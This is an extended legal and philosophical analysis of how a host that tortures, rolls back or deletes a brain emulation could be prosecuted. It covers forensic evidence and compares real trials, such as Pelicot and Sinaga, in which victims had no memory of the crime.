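Suppose a legislature has extended the offences against the person to emulations. A charge of assault would still fit the rollback case badly. In English law, a person commits assault by making somebody expect immediate unlawful force, and battery by applying force to their body. Neither offence requires the victim to remember anything. Hitting a sleeping stranger, for example, is a battery. The difficulty is that the host changed numbers in a computer's memory without touching anyone. A prosecutor would have to argue that those numbers, or the simulated body they produce, are the only body Mara has.

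English judges have stretched these offences before. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords accepted that silent telephone calls could be an assault and that a recognised psychiatric illness could be bodily harm. The Court of Appeal had already decided that ordinary fear or distress is not enough. Mara had no illness at 13:00, so a charge of causing bodily harm would have to rest on her condition just before the rollback. A 2003 High Court decision gives that argument some support. It held that a momentary loss of consciousness was actual bodily harm, although the victim had woken up almost at once. Even so, a conviction for assault would reflect very little of the seriousness of deliberately inflicting 40 hours of agony.

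### Torture

Article 1 of the United Nations Convention against Torture describes Mara's treatment much better. The table takes its elements one at a time.

| Element of Article 1 | Mara's 40 hours |
|---|---|
| Severe pain or suffering, physical or mental | Present, if she is conscious |
| Inflicted intentionally | Present; the pain was the host's method |
| On a person | Depends on the legal status of emulations |
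| For a purpose such as obtaining information, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for a discriminatory reason | Present; the host wanted obedience |
| By a public official, or with an official's instigation, consent or acquiescence | Absent if the host is an ordinary company |
| Not arising only from lawful sanctions | Present; no court had sentenced her to anything |

Article 1 does not require lasting injury or any memory of the event. The offence is complete once the pain has been inflicted for the forbidden purpose, so the host had arguably committed it by 09:05, and restoring the snapshot at 13:00 did not change that.

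The missing element is an official's involvement, which would be present if a government ran the server, or if officials knew what the host was doing and let it continue. To charge purely private torture, a prosecutor needs a broader domestic offence, such as the one in Queensland's criminal code. It punishes the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering on a person, "whether temporary or permanent", and does not require an official to be involved. If it were extended to emulations, it would cover Mara's case almost exactly.

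American federal law shows how a small difference in drafting could let the host escape conviction. The federal torture statute, which applies to officials acting abroad, also covers severe physical or mental pain. But it defines severe mental pain as "prolonged mental harm" from certain causes, such as a threat of death. A Justice Department memorandum of 2002, later withdrawn, took this to mean harm lasting months or even years. The statute sets no such requirement for physical pain. The host's lawyers would argue that a being without flesh can have only mental pain, and that the rollback ended any mental harm after four hours. The prosecutor would answer that Mara felt her limbs burn as the woman she was copied from would have, and that "physical" describes the kind of pain, not the material of the nerves. A legislature could avoid the dispute by leaving out the word "prolonged".

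### Is a rollback a death?

At 13:00 the host also ended the branch that had been running since 09:00. Whether that was a killing depends on what happened to the woman who was in pain at 12:59.

On one reading, Mara forgot the forty hours. Burkett (2025), in *Memory Erasure and Forgetting Who You Are*, observes that people survive losing some memories, and suggests that a person ceases to exist only after losing a "critical mass" of important ones. Forty hours is a tiny part of an adult's life. Bostrom and Shulman believe that an emulated human can survive interruption as a patient survives a coma, and that even a transfer from one computer to another can preserve what matters in survival. If these views are right, the Mara of 09:00 is still alive at 13:00. She has lost a working week of experience, and the crime against her resembles drugging.

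On the other reading, the woman at 12:59 died. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, an AI person restored in August from a backup made in March. Should she go to prison for a crime she committed in July? Shriya could reply that if engineers had installed the March backup in a second body immediately, nobody would blame that second Shriya for what the first one did in July. In her case, the only difference is that they waited to install it. The same argument applies to victims. If Mara's host had started the 09:00 snapshot on another machine at 09:00, there would have been two women by 12:59, and deleting one would have killed her. Waiting until 13:00 to start the snapshot does not obviously make the same deletion harmless.

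A defender of the amnesia reading can object that this argument proves too much, because it would let us redescribe any forgotten evening as the death of the person who lived through it. But in ordinary amnesia, the brain that went through the evening is still there the next morning, and everything except the missing memories carries over, including a hangover and perhaps a new dislike of alcohol. In a rollback, nothing carries over from 12:59 to 13:00, because the host restarted Mara from the 09:00 snapshot. The survival of the 09:00 Mara therefore doesn't show that the woman of 12:59 survived.

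Whether a rollback is amnesia or death depends on which connection between earlier and later states the law should protect. It is amnesia if similarity to the earlier person is enough for survival, but death if a person survives only when her latest state goes on to shape what comes next. No scan or experiment could settle the question, because both sides agree about everything that happened in the machine.

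Neither answer works well as a general rule. If every rollback were a killing, an engineer who wound an emulation back ten seconds to clear a fault would be guilty of murder, but if none were, a host could return a woman of fifty to a snapshot taken when she was twenty without this counting as a killing. Schwitzgebel thinks that death for such beings is a matter of degree, and that a restoration from childhood would be much more like death than one from five months ago. A legislature could follow him by creating a separate offence of destroying part of an emulation's life without her consent, with a penalty that rises with the subjective time lost. Mara's prosecutor could charge that offence without persuading a jury to agree on a theory of personal identity.

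To prove homicide, the prosecutor would also have to show that the ending was permanent. Most US states define death as the irreversible loss of heartbeat and breathing or of all brain function. Emulations would need different tests, but irreversibility will still matter. If the host kept a copy of the 12:59 state, the woman in it has not died and could be started again. The killing, if there was one, happened when the host destroyed the last copy, possibly months after the torture and on another continent.

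### The copy in the variant

In the variant, Mara works through the morning while the host torments a second copy and deletes it. The torture charge is unchanged, but the charge of killing is much stronger because no later person woke up in the copy's place, so nobody can say that she merely forgot. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make a similar distinction in their story of Emma, an emulation whose developers repeatedly erase her memory and delete her copies. They allow that a person may survive memory erasure, but regard deleting copies outright as destroying distinct people.

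The host will point out that Mara is alive and has nearly everything the copy had. Schwitzgebel raises a similar point when he asks whether killing somebody is still murder if she had a backup from ten days before. The survival of an identical twin has never been a defence to murder, but a twin doesn't share her sister's memories, and Mara shares all of the copy's up to 09:00. A judge might reasonably think that less was lost than in an ordinary murder, but it would be odd to treat the loss as nothing. The rollback and the variant erase the same 40 hours of life, and the variant leaves slightly more behind because the surviving Mara also keeps her morning's work. A court that convicts of murder in the variant but finds only amnesia after the rollback has to explain why the existence of another Mara makes the same loss a death.

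The indictment has to identify the dead woman. *Replication Ethics* (2017) warns that even a conscious emulation may not be the same person as the one whose brain it copies, and the same caution applies to copies of an emulation. The prosecutor should therefore describe the victim as the person whose run started from the 09:00 snapshot and ended at 13:00, so that the jury doesn't have to decide whether she was "really" Mara.

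Making the copy may be a crime in itself. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping or human trafficking, and Mara would be a victim of that offence even though she never knew about it. Bradley and Saad say that the developers wrong Emma by creating her for their own purposes while foreseeing the harm they will do her. Mara's host went beyond foreseeing harm, because it made the copy in order to torment somebody.

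### Ten identical copies

If the host starts ten copies from the snapshot and torments them all in exactly the same way, so that their computations are identical, the prosecutor has to decide whether to charge one count or ten.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that two independent runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. Ten runs of 40 subjective hours of agony would therefore contain 400 hours of it. In a 2006 paper, *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom called this view duplication and the opposing view unification. Under unification, experiences that are identical in every way are a single experience, so running the program on more machines adds no suffering, and the ten runs would contain 40 hours of agony in total.

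The sooner the copies diverge, the smaller the difference. If they remain identical for the first *D* subjective hours and then separate, unification gives a total of *D* + 10(40 − *D*), or 400 − 9*D*. That is 310 hours if they separate after ten hours, and 399.85 if they separate after one minute. Copies normally diverge soon, so the dispute affects the count only if the host deliberately kept them synchronised.

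Under unification, a host could torment a thousand copies of a person and answer for only one victim, as long as it kept their thoughts identical. It could also delete 999 of them and argue that nothing had been lost while one remained. Duplication raises a problem with computers that run every calculation on two processors and compare the results to catch errors. If Mara is on such a machine, a strict believer in duplication might have to say that the host tortured two people without knowing it. Bostrom and Shulman's condition that the runs be independent may exclude this, but a court would still have to decide how separate two processors have to be.

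For ordinary purposes, the prosecutor should charge ten counts. The host started ten separate runs, could have stopped any one of them, and presumably believed it had ten victims. A judge who doubts that the suffering was ten times as great can order the sentences to run at the same time.

### Who may complain, and when

A state can usually prosecute a serious crime without a complaint from the victim, as it does in murder cases. The Convention against Torture also requires states to investigate wherever there is reasonable ground to believe that torture took place. Prosecuting a minor offence can require a complaint. German prosecutors, for example, generally need a request from the victim to pursue a simple assault, unless there is a special public interest in the case. The victim has three months to make the request, starting when she knows about the act and who committed it, so for Mara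 the period might never begin.

Someone still has to speak for the victim when the court considers compensation, publicity or a plea bargain. In the chapter *Rules* of *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson suggests consulting close copies about an erased emulation's wishes. Mara is the obvious candidate in the variant because nobody alive knows better what the copy cared about at 09:00, but she cannot know what the copy wanted by noon. She also depends on the host for her existence and may want the matter dropped. Muzyka considered placing a new upload under its original's guardianship for three to five years, with an appointed representative if the original dies. Here an independent representative would be safer from the start, like the one a court appoints for a child whose parents are suspects.

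Limitation periods, which bar a prosecution after a fixed time, cause more trouble. England has none for serious crimes, but most US federal offences have a limit of five years. At Mara's speed, five years by the clock are 50 years of her life. If the host pauses her, she experiences none of that time, and a guilty host could keep her in storage until the deadline passes. Counting subjective time would make this worse, because although the period would stop while a victim was paused, police would have only six months by the clock when a victim ran at Mara's speed.

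Many American states do not start the limitation period for crimes against children until the victims grow up, because a child in an abuser's home cannot be expected to report him. An emulation is in that position for as long as her host controls her memory and her contact with the outside world. The period should therefore start when somebody independent of the host discovers evidence of the abuse. Honest hosts could fairly object to a permanent threat of prosecution after their records are gone. For lesser offences, a long final deadline in calendar time would meet that concern. Torture and killing could be exempt from any deadline, as murder already is in most places.

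### Consent given in advance

The host may produce a recording from 08:59 in which Mara agrees to everything. Ordinary criminal law gives such agreement limited weight. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of men who had injured willing partners for sexual pleasure, because consent was no defence to harm of that seriousness. *R v J.A.* (2011) concerned sexual activity with a woman who had agreed beforehand to be made unconscious. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that she had to be capable of consenting throughout, so that she could change her mind. Mara was awake for all 40 hours, so under that rule her agreement would end as soon as she asked the host to stop. The same would apply to the copy in the variant.

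Consent can also be worthless from the start. Bostrom and Shulman warn that it cannot reliably protect digital minds, because a company can engineer consent or make many copies of one unusually compliant person. In Bradley and Saad's story, the developers work out which mental states make Emma most productive, and find that she does many office tasks better when she believes she has just returned from a holiday. A host could similarly look for the mood in which Mara is most likely to agree to pain.

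The host could also keep asking until she agrees. Suppose Mara would accept the host's terms only once in a hundred attempts, depending on small changes in wording or mood. Each time she refuses, the host rolls her back to the moment before the question and tries again. After 300 attempts, it has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. If each attempt lasts a subjective minute, all 300 take half an hour by the clock. The host keeps the recording of her saying yes, and Mara will sincerely confirm that she was asked once and agreed. A court should therefore give no weight to an emulation's advance consent unless the host can account for every other time it asked her.

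## What evidence survives a rollback or deletion

Whichever charge the prosecutor chooses, the proof will have to come from outside Mara's mind. The clocks, storage drives, electricity meter and staff on duty all continue past 13:00, but some of the evidence they hold disappears within minutes. An investigator should collect it roughly in the order it disappears.

### Clocks that disagree

When Mara restarts at 13:00, any clock that the host saved in her snapshot reads 09:00. Computers normally correct their clocks over the network, so the mismatch may last only until the next correction.

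Mara's own clock would be poor evidence in any case. *CloRoFor* (Battistoni, Di Pietro and Lombardi, 2015) examines virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on other computers. A virtual machine gets the time from the physical machine it runs on, so whoever administers the physical machine can falsify both clocks. Sending the logs to another company does not help, because they already contain the false time. *CloRoFor* proposes monitoring programs that report to a trusted outside controller. But if a dishonest host can forge the reports, the controller detects nothing, and investigators have to infer the time from outside by sending requests and studying the replies.

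The host could hide the jump by leaving Mara's clock four hours behind and running it 1 per cent fast until it caught up, which would take 400 hours, or about 17 days. The trick would fail as soon as she wrote to somebody on another company's machine, because that company's records would show a message stamped 09:05 arriving at 13:05.

Timing evidence is no help in the variant, and after the rollback it proves only that four hours are missing.

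### Deleted states and backups

Deleting a file often leaves its contents behind. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a deleted file as one that has been erased logically but not necessarily physically. The operating system removes the file from its index and marks the space as free, but the contents remain until new data replaces them.

Rollback software can leave even more evidence. *V-BOINC* (2013) describes how one common program handles snapshots of a virtual machine. After each snapshot, the program records all changes to the machine's disk in a separate file, and restoring the snapshot only switches files. If Mara's host used a similar system, the changes to her disk since 09:00 might survive the rollback intact. Her working memory at 12:59 would survive only if the host had saved that too. V-BOINC also deletes outdated snapshot files to save space, so a missing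 file does not prove that anyone meant to hide evidence.

Solid-state drives can destroy this evidence quickly. When a user deletes a file, the operating system uses a command called TRIM to tell the drive which blocks it no longer needs, and the drive then wipes them in the background. *SSD Forensic* (Hadi, Khan and Harris, 2023) reviews an experiment in which researchers filled a drive with text, reformatted it and cut the power. When they restored the power, the drive started wiping, and within a few minutes the data was unrecoverable. A write blocker, which stops an investigator's computer from altering a drive, made no difference. Police could therefore destroy evidence by switching on drives they had seized from the host. Another study in the review found that TRIM did not work over a USB connection, so the data stayed recoverable.

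The same drives can also keep data that their owner thinks he has overwritten. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, give the example of a drive that holds 1,024 gigabytes, of which the user can reach only 900. The drive moves data among all its cells to spread the wear, so traces may remain in the other 124 gigabytes. A snapshot of Mara, at the low estimate of 1.3 petabytes, would fill about 1,450 such drives, which would have roughly 180 terabytes of hidden cells in total.

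An examiner could compare scattered fragments with the 09:00 snapshot, even though nobody could restart a mind from them. Exact matches would show only that somebody had stored Mara's state where they were found, while near-matches would suggest that a run had continued from the snapshot. In the variant, the examiner could also compare the fragments with saved states of the Mara who worked that morning. Near-matches that belong to neither the snapshot nor those saved states might be the first physical sign of a second copy.

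An easier method for a host that encrypts its storage is to destroy the key. The key may be only 32 bytes long, but destroying it makes petabytes of data unreadable. Chandramouli and Hibbard say this may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage. The investigator can still note the unreadable file's size and date and look for another copy of the key.

Backups usually last longer. If the host's system automatically saved every emulation on the hour, it would have stored Mara at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00, after 10, 20 and 30 subjective hours of pain. The host might forget to delete one of these backups. In the variant, the system might never have saved the copy, because nobody had registered it.

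### Work, messages and bills

Investigators may be able to trace whatever the host copied off the machine before 13:00. Suppose only Mara knew a certain password, and someone used it at 12:40. After the rollback, she can say she had told nobody by 09:00. In the variant, her evidence is stronger because she remembers the whole morning and can say she never gave the password away. The host would have to explain how it got the password without her, perhaps by claiming someone had guessed it. Finished work is also useful evidence if it is in Mara's style, would have taken her a week, and is unfamiliar to her.

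Investigators can use bills to check the host's explanation. A paused emulation needs storage but hardly any processing. If the host says it paused Mara for four hours, but the meter shows her machine working at its usual rate, the explanation is probably false. In the variant, the host did roughly twice the computing Mara alone needed. Running the copy faster would make the extra use appear as a short spike instead of a long rise, but it would not reduce the total by much, because 40 subjective hours take about the same computation at any speed. A large company running thousands of emulations might not notice a spike or a rise. Bills also cannot show what the program was doing.

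Outsiders hold many of these records. The electricity supplier keeps its own invoices, often for years, and the host cannot edit a message once it reaches another company's customer.

### Colleagues, staff and archived copies

Witnesses' memories last longer than most files, but the host may control those memories too. If the engineer who ran the job is an emulation on the host's machines, the host can roll him back along with Mara. Investigators should therefore start by interviewing biological staff and emulations that run elsewhere. Mara's colleagues can confirm her absence after the rollback, but in the variant their honest testimony will support the host.

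Emulations can also provide evidence that human suspects cannot. In *Rules*, Hanson suggests consulting copies of minds archived just before an event to learn what those people knew and intended. If a backup of the engineer from 08:55 exists, investigators could ask it whether he had received an order to hurt Mara. Her 09:00 snapshot could show what she had refused to do. But the engineer's backup would not know whether anyone carried out the plan, or about any order that arrived after 08:55.

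Archived suspects also need protection. An investigator could restart the engineer fifty times and keep only the interview in which he confessed, just as a host could restart Mara until she consented. A court should require a recording of every interview, and the engineer's right to silence should cover his copies.

Hanson also expects that even shallow mind reading would help the law detect pain, intent and lies. After an exact rollback, it would be useful only on suspects or on a stored state of the branch that suffered.

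Editing leaves different evidence from other forms of erasure. The victim lived through the missing hours and kept running afterwards, so her clock is right and her colleagues may remember her being there. A backup made between the abuse and the edit would still contain the memory, and comparing it with her present state might show where somebody edited her.

| Erasure | Victim's clock | Storage | Outside records | Witnesses |
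|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Jumps, unless the host disguises it | Later states, backups or fragments | Computing during a supposed pause; work she does not recognise | Colleagues who noticed her absence; staff |
| Editing | Right, although her memory has a hole | Backups with the memory intact | Messages and work from hours she cannot recall | The victim, on what she still remembers; colleagues; staff |
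| Deleting a separate copy | Right | Fragments of a second mind | Extra computing; use of secrets only she knew | Staff; the survivor, on the shared past only |

### Waking the branch that suffered

The best evidence would be a complete stored state of the emulation from 12:59. The host might have kept one to use again, as some real offenders have kept recordings that were later used to convict them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of the most advanced AI systems store the full state of each system when they end it, so that somebody could later revive it. They suggest that spending on the order of 0.1 per cent of the budget on this may be reasonable. A similar rule for emulations would preserve the victims as well as the evidence.

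For the woman in the file, no time has passed since 12:59, so a careless technician could wake her in the middle of the torture. Even with the painful signals removed, she would remember nearly 40 hours of agony and learn that another Mara now has her home and job. Nobody can ask for her consent without waking her. An independent representative should decide whether to wake her, rather than Mara, who may badly want to find out what happened.

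Leaving her in storage is not neutral either, since she could live again and has done nothing to deserve indefinite suspension. If the court wakes her, it has to ensure she can go on living afterwards. Deleting her after taking her evidence, or rolling her back without her consent to spare her the memory, would repeat part of the host's crime.

If several backups exist, investigators could start with the earliest one in which the victim can identify the torturer. A copy of her restored from a 09:06 backup would remember one hour of pain, which might be enough to prove the offence without waking a later copy who remembers almost forty hours.

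### Running the morning again

If the host saved no later state, investigators may still be able to recreate one. The host had to keep the 09:00 snapshot to restore Mara. That snapshot and a complete record of the inputs, including any random numbers, determine every later state.

Programmers use this principle to find faults. *Engineering Record and Replay for Deployability* (2017) describes RR, a tool that draws a boundary around a group of running programs. It records everything that crosses the boundary and every chance event inside, then feeds it all back in a second run. If the record is complete, the second run matches the first. *Execution replay and debugging* explains that some signals interrupt a program, so a faithful replay has to deliver them at exactly the same point. For Mara, the record would need to include the painful signals, everything the host said to her, and when each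 arrived.

Re-running an emulation from a perfect record can still produce different events on a different machine. Computers round most results when they calculate with decimals, so the order of additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds down twice, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026). *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that some chips also hold intermediate results in their own formats.

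*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding that changing a single bit at the start of a neural network's training led to a vastly different final network. If an emulated brain is as sensitive, a rerun might match the original run for a while and then diverge. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking how a contractor trained a language model, achieved exact repetition, but only when the hardware and software matched. Police should therefore seize the host's machines as well as its files.

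A rerun also has to be compared with something from the original run, such as a hash. This is a short code calculated from a file, and if the file changes, the code almost certainly does too. *Themis* (2026), a tool for testing file systems, calculates a hash each time it restores a snapshot to confirm that it is starting from the same state. If the host had recorded a hash of the 12:59 state and the rerun produced the same one, the inputs would almost certainly be genuine. A distinctive document that Mara wrote under torture could serve the same purpose if the rerun reproduced it. Without such a match, the rerun would show only how she would have reacted to inputs that anyone could have made up.

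The moral objection is more serious. The woman in the rerun would suffer as the first one did, and if two runs contain twice as much experience as one, the total would rise from 40 hours of agony to 80. A police laboratory that did this would fit the Convention against Torture's definition of torture better than a private host does, because an official would be deliberately inflicting severe pain to obtain information. An exact rerun might add no suffering if identical experiences count only once, but the laboratory could not be sure beforehand that the rerun would be exact, and a court should not risk 40 hours of torture on a disputed theory.

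A shorter rerun would do less harm. ReplayAudit uses selective replay, which recomputes parts of a job instead of the whole. Replaying 1 per cent of Mara's ordeal would still mean 24 subjective minutes of torture. It would also require saved states from the middle of the morning, and an examiner who has those may not need to run her at all.

### Reading stored states without running them

The forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* helps to show what an examiner might safely do. After the kidnapping described earlier, the puzzle moves through four scenarios:

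- A computer simulates the victim's brain under torture.
- The computer stores every step of that simulation, then loads the steps back into memory one after another.
- It does the same with encrypted steps, after someone has lost the key.
- It uses a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, so that the steps look like pure noise.

The poster was fairly sure that the simulation was wrong and that writing noise to memory was harmless, but could not find the point where the wrong disappeared.

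Most of those who replied drew the line between the first two scenarios. They thought the victim suffered when the computer calculated each state from the one before, and that loading stored states caused no further suffering. One argued that in real torture, changing what the torturer does changes what the victim feels, whereas a recording stays the same whatever anyone does. The poster responded by describing a computer that randomly chooses, at each step, whether to calculate the next state or load a stored copy of it. No outside observer could tell which it had done. Another commenter compared running such a machine to Russian roulette, because it risks causing suffering even if none occurs.

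Philosophers have argued about the same distinction. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) summarises Tim Maudlin's example of two machines, Klara and Olympia. Klara performs a conscious computation, and Olympia goes through the same states by reading them from a recording. If one state had been different, Klara would have responded to the change, but Olympia would have continued with the recording. That seems to explain why only Klara is conscious, but an engineer could attach spare Klaras to Olympia to take over if anything departed from the recording. Nothing ever does, so the spares stay idle, and it would be strange if idle machinery made Olympia conscious.

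*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers that the capacity to respond differently must be part of the system's current causal structure. Disconnected spare machinery does not count, and a replayed recording has too little of this capacity to be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the objection that consciousness should depend on what a brain actually does, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. Anaesthesia, for example, presumably works by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened. If the objection is right, a replay that repeated enough of the original activity might cause pain.

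An examiner can avoid most of this dispute by opening a single state as a file and measuring the activity in the parts of the brain that process pain, instead of replaying the states in order. In the story *a simulacrum of revenge*, a djinn who wants a simulated man to suffer finds a way to calculate his state at any moment without the steps in between. It then worries that a single moment may be too short for him to feel anything. That possibility should reassure the examiner, since it would mean that inspecting one state doesn't cause more suffering, but the story does not settle the question.

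She would probably have only scattered moments to work with. The forum poster estimated that storing one byte per synapse every millisecond would take 120 petabytes a second. At that rate, a full recording of Mara's 40 hours would fill about 17 million petabytes. One snapshot per subjective hour would need only 52 petabytes at the low estimate.

Investigators already read the memory of ordinary computers from outside. *Cloud Forensics* (2013) describes examining a virtual machine through the software that runs it, without changing the machine. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) notes that pausing the machine first keeps its memory consistent. The raw data is hard to interpret without a guide to how the operating system arranges its memory.

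No such guide exists for emulated brains, and engineers might learn to run them long before they can interpret them. Researchers could start one by asking willing emulations to report mild pains and recording their states as they do. The defence would be entitled to ask how often the method misclassified fear, or a vivid memory of pain, as pain itself. The court should also forbid any tool that interprets a state by predicting what Mara would say next, since a good enough prediction might require running her. Encryption would not make this safe, because a laboratory could run her on encrypted data without anyone seeing the result, and she might still feel everything.

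### Forged states and planted records

A competitor who had stolen the 09:00 snapshot could plant a tormented copy of Mara on the host's drives. A guilty host could prepare a copy who remembers a quiet morning of maintenance tests. Either could forge logs to match.

Editing a false memory into an emulated mind requires knowing how the brain stores memories. If nobody knows that, the simplest way to fake the state of a tortured mind is to torture a mind. A convincing state would then prove that somebody had suffered, but not who was responsible or when it happened.

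The contents of a saved state can show the earliest date it could have been completed, but not the latest. If an emulated woman remembers a headline published at 10:30 one morning, her file can't have been finished before then, but a forger could have shown her the headline a year later. To establish the latest possible date, the court needs a hash of the file that someone outside the host's control received at a known time. Such a hash is unlikely to exist unless the law required these records in advance.

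If the prosecution finds a short key that decrypts an unreadable file into a tormented Mara, that is good evidence of what the file contains, because there are far too few short keys for one of them to produce a coherent mind by chance. With a one-time pad, whose key is as long as the file, the result proves nothing. Anyone with a state of the right length can calculate a key that turns the file into that state, so one expert could extract Mara in agony and another could extract her on holiday from the same file.

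The court also has to know what happened to the evidence after police seized it. The usual method is to hash the data immediately and check that later copies have the same hash. One of the studies that Hadi and colleagues review found that the hash of a drive's copy could depend on how the investigator connected the drive. A mismatch may therefore have an innocent cause, so police should record what equipment they use and let a defence expert watch the copying.

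The best protection against forgery is agreement between sources that no single person controls. If someone planted a forged saved state of the emulated mind, the electricity supplier's readings would show no matching rise at the time of the alleged abuse, and the forger would not know which password somebody used then unless he had inside help. If the prosecution's only evidence is a file that an employee with a grudge says he found on a drive, the court should acquit.

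## Real trials in which victims had no memory of the crime

Courts have convicted people of serious crimes against victims who could not confirm or deny the charge. In two French cases and one in England, the offenders assaulted people who were unconscious or heavily sedated, and many of the victims learned what had happened from the police. In a Montreal civil case that has not yet reached trial, psychiatric patients say that the treatment itself destroyed their memories.

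### The Pelicot recordings

In September 2020, a supermarket security guard in France caught Dominique Pelicot secretly filming up women's skirts. Police then found more than 20,000 photos and videos on his computer drives, according to ABC News' *Verdicts are due in the historic French rape trial*. For almost a decade he had hidden tranquillisers in his wife's food and drink, raped her while she was unconscious, and filmed other men raping her at his invitation.

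Police counted 72 men in the videos but could not identify all of them. Fifty-one men, including Pelicot, stood trial, and the judges convicted them all in December 2024. Pelicot, who admitted what he had done, received the maximum sentence of 20 years. The others received between three and 15 years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

Gisèle Pelicot could not describe the assaults, but she could tell investigators about her blackouts, which became more frequent after the couple retired to Mazan in 2013 and stopped once her husband was in custody. Police learned from his medical records that doctors had prescribed him hundreds of tranquilliser tablets. The blackouts and prescriptions supported the charge, but they could not have identified the men who came to the house. The recordings helped police find those men and showed that she was clearly unconscious, which undermined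 claims that she had been pretending to sleep or had taken part willingly.

Beardsley (2024) reported in *Dozens of men are found guilty in mass rape case* that many of the men did not confess even after the court had watched the videos on large screens. They mostly disputed what they had intended. Some said that Pelicot had misled them into thinking the couple were playing a consensual game. Others argued that a husband's consent covered his wife, or suggested that Pelicot had drugged them too.

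Only one of them, a construction worker named Husamettin Dogan, took his case to an appeal trial. He denied intending to rape anyone and said that Pelicot had deceived him. The prosecutor argued that nobody in 2025 could take a woman's silence for agreement. In October 2025, three judges and a jury upheld his conviction and raised his sentence from nine years to ten, according to Euronews' *French court increases sentence to 10 years*.

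An engineer who hurt Mara on her host's orders could similarly claim that the host told him she had agreed, or that the program was only a crude simulation. A recording of the session would prove what he did, but the prosecutor would also need his instructions and messages to show what he knew.

### The surgeon's notebooks

The case against Joël Le Scouarnec, a French surgeon, began when a six-year-old neighbour told her parents that he had touched her over the fence between their properties. Police searched his home and found diaries in which he had recorded years of abuse alongside his victims' names. In May 2025, a court in Brittany found him guilty of raping and sexually assaulting 299 children between 1989 and 2014 (Nilsson-Julien and Khatsenkova, 2025, *French court sentences ex-surgeon to 20 years in prison*). The children, whose average age was 11, were mostly hospital patients who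 were unconscious or sedated at the time.

A diary is weaker evidence than a film because its writer may have made things up. Investigators can reduce that doubt by checking the diary against records that other people kept. Some of Le Scouarnec's victims did not remember being in hospital, and learned that they had been patients only when they looked at their medical records. A diary that repeatedly names children who were on the ward on the dates of its entries is harder to dismiss as fantasy, although the hospital records alone do not show that an assault took place. A prosecutor could likewise check a host's private notes about Mara against the electricity supplier's readings.

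The authorities had missed an earlier chance to stop Le Scouarnec. In 2005 a court gave him a suspended sentence for possessing child abuse images. Nobody suspended his medical licence or limited his contact with children, and he continued to abuse patients.

### Films of sleeping men in Manchester

Reynhard Sinaga, a postgraduate student, approached young men on nights out in Manchester, invited them to his flat, and gave them a drink containing a drug that was almost certainly GHB. In June 2017, one of them, a teenager, woke during an assault, fought him off and called the police, who found Sinaga badly injured and arrested the teenager. The BBC's *Reynhard Sinaga* describes how Sinaga kept asking for a phone from his hospital bed, gave several false PINs, and tried to grab it, so an officer seized it and found a film of the assault. That phone and another contained about 800 videos.

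Juries in four trials convicted him of 159 offences against 48 men, and he received a life sentence. The prosecution repeatedly told jurors that its evidence was "the films, the films, the films", according to Exchange Chambers' *Largest rape trial in UK history*. Police had found no GHB in the flat and had not tested the last victim in time, so experts compared the drug's known effects with the films and with what the men remembered of their drinks and of waking up.

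Sinaga claimed that every man had agreed to act out a fantasy by pretending to be asleep. In the first trial he denied that the snoring on the films was snoring, and in the last he called it role-play. Because he insisted that the men were awake and willing, jurors had to watch hours of footage to see that they were not. The men also gave evidence, and one called Sinaga's story "absolutely farcical" when a lawyer put it to him. Someone who cannot remember a night can still tell a court whether he would have agreed to such a thing. Mara could do the same by describing demands she had refused before 09:00.

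### The Montreal patients

In the French and English cases, drugs mostly stopped the victims from forming memories of the assaults. The Montreal patients say they lost older memories as well. Between 1948 and 1964, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron and his staff gave patients at the Allan Memorial Institute a treatment called depatterning. The plaintiffs say the staff tried to erase patients' memories with drug-induced comas, sensory deprivation and intensive electroshock, then played them recorded messages on a loop. Éducaloi's *A Class Action for Victims of the MKULTRA Program* reports that some patients forgot their native language, occupation or spouse. Of the kinds of erasure a host could use, this most resembles a very crude form of editing.

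Lana Ponting was 16 when a judge sent her to the institute in 1958 for disobedience. She told the BBC, in *At 16, I was experimented on by the CIA*, that she remembered little of what happened there or in the years that followed. In 1992 the Canadian government paid C$100,000 each to 77 former patients without admitting liability. Ponting received nothing, because she did not yet know she was a victim. Much of what she now knows comes from her medical file, in which Cameron described how she reacted to the drugs he gave her.

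Ponting is now one of two named plaintiffs in a class action against the Canadian government, McGill University and the Royal Victoria Hospital, which ran the institute. Quebec's Superior Court authorised the action in July 2025. The hospital sought permission to appeal, partly because former patients had lost two similar cases. Justice Marcotte of the Quebec Court of Appeal refused on 13 November in *Judgment Rejecting Permission to Appeal* (2025). She noted that the earlier patients had brought ordinary malpractice claims, while the new plaintiffs allege a systematic programme of abusive experiments.

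The class action can therefore proceed towards trial, but no court has yet decided whether the defendants were at fault. Even if the plaintiffs prove fault, each class member will have to prove that they were a direct or indirect victim of the treatment. The United States government, whose CIA secretly supported Cameron's research, is no longer a defendant. The Quebec courts granted it immunity, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal, according to CTV News' *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Montreal brainwashing experiments case*.

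Relatives of other patients lost a separate action in October 2025 because they had sued too late. Alison Steel, whose mother was one of Cameron's patients, had brought it for herself and 50 others. Under the rule in the Quebec Superior Court's *Judgment Dismissing Steel Action* (2025), a claimant has three years from when she knows enough about the fault, her injury and the connection between them. She gets no extra time for not knowing her legal rights. Steel said that until 2017 she had believed the earlier defeats ruled out any claim. The judge found that she had known the facts by 2014, when she saw a documentary about the treatments and hired a lawyer. She did not sue until 2019.

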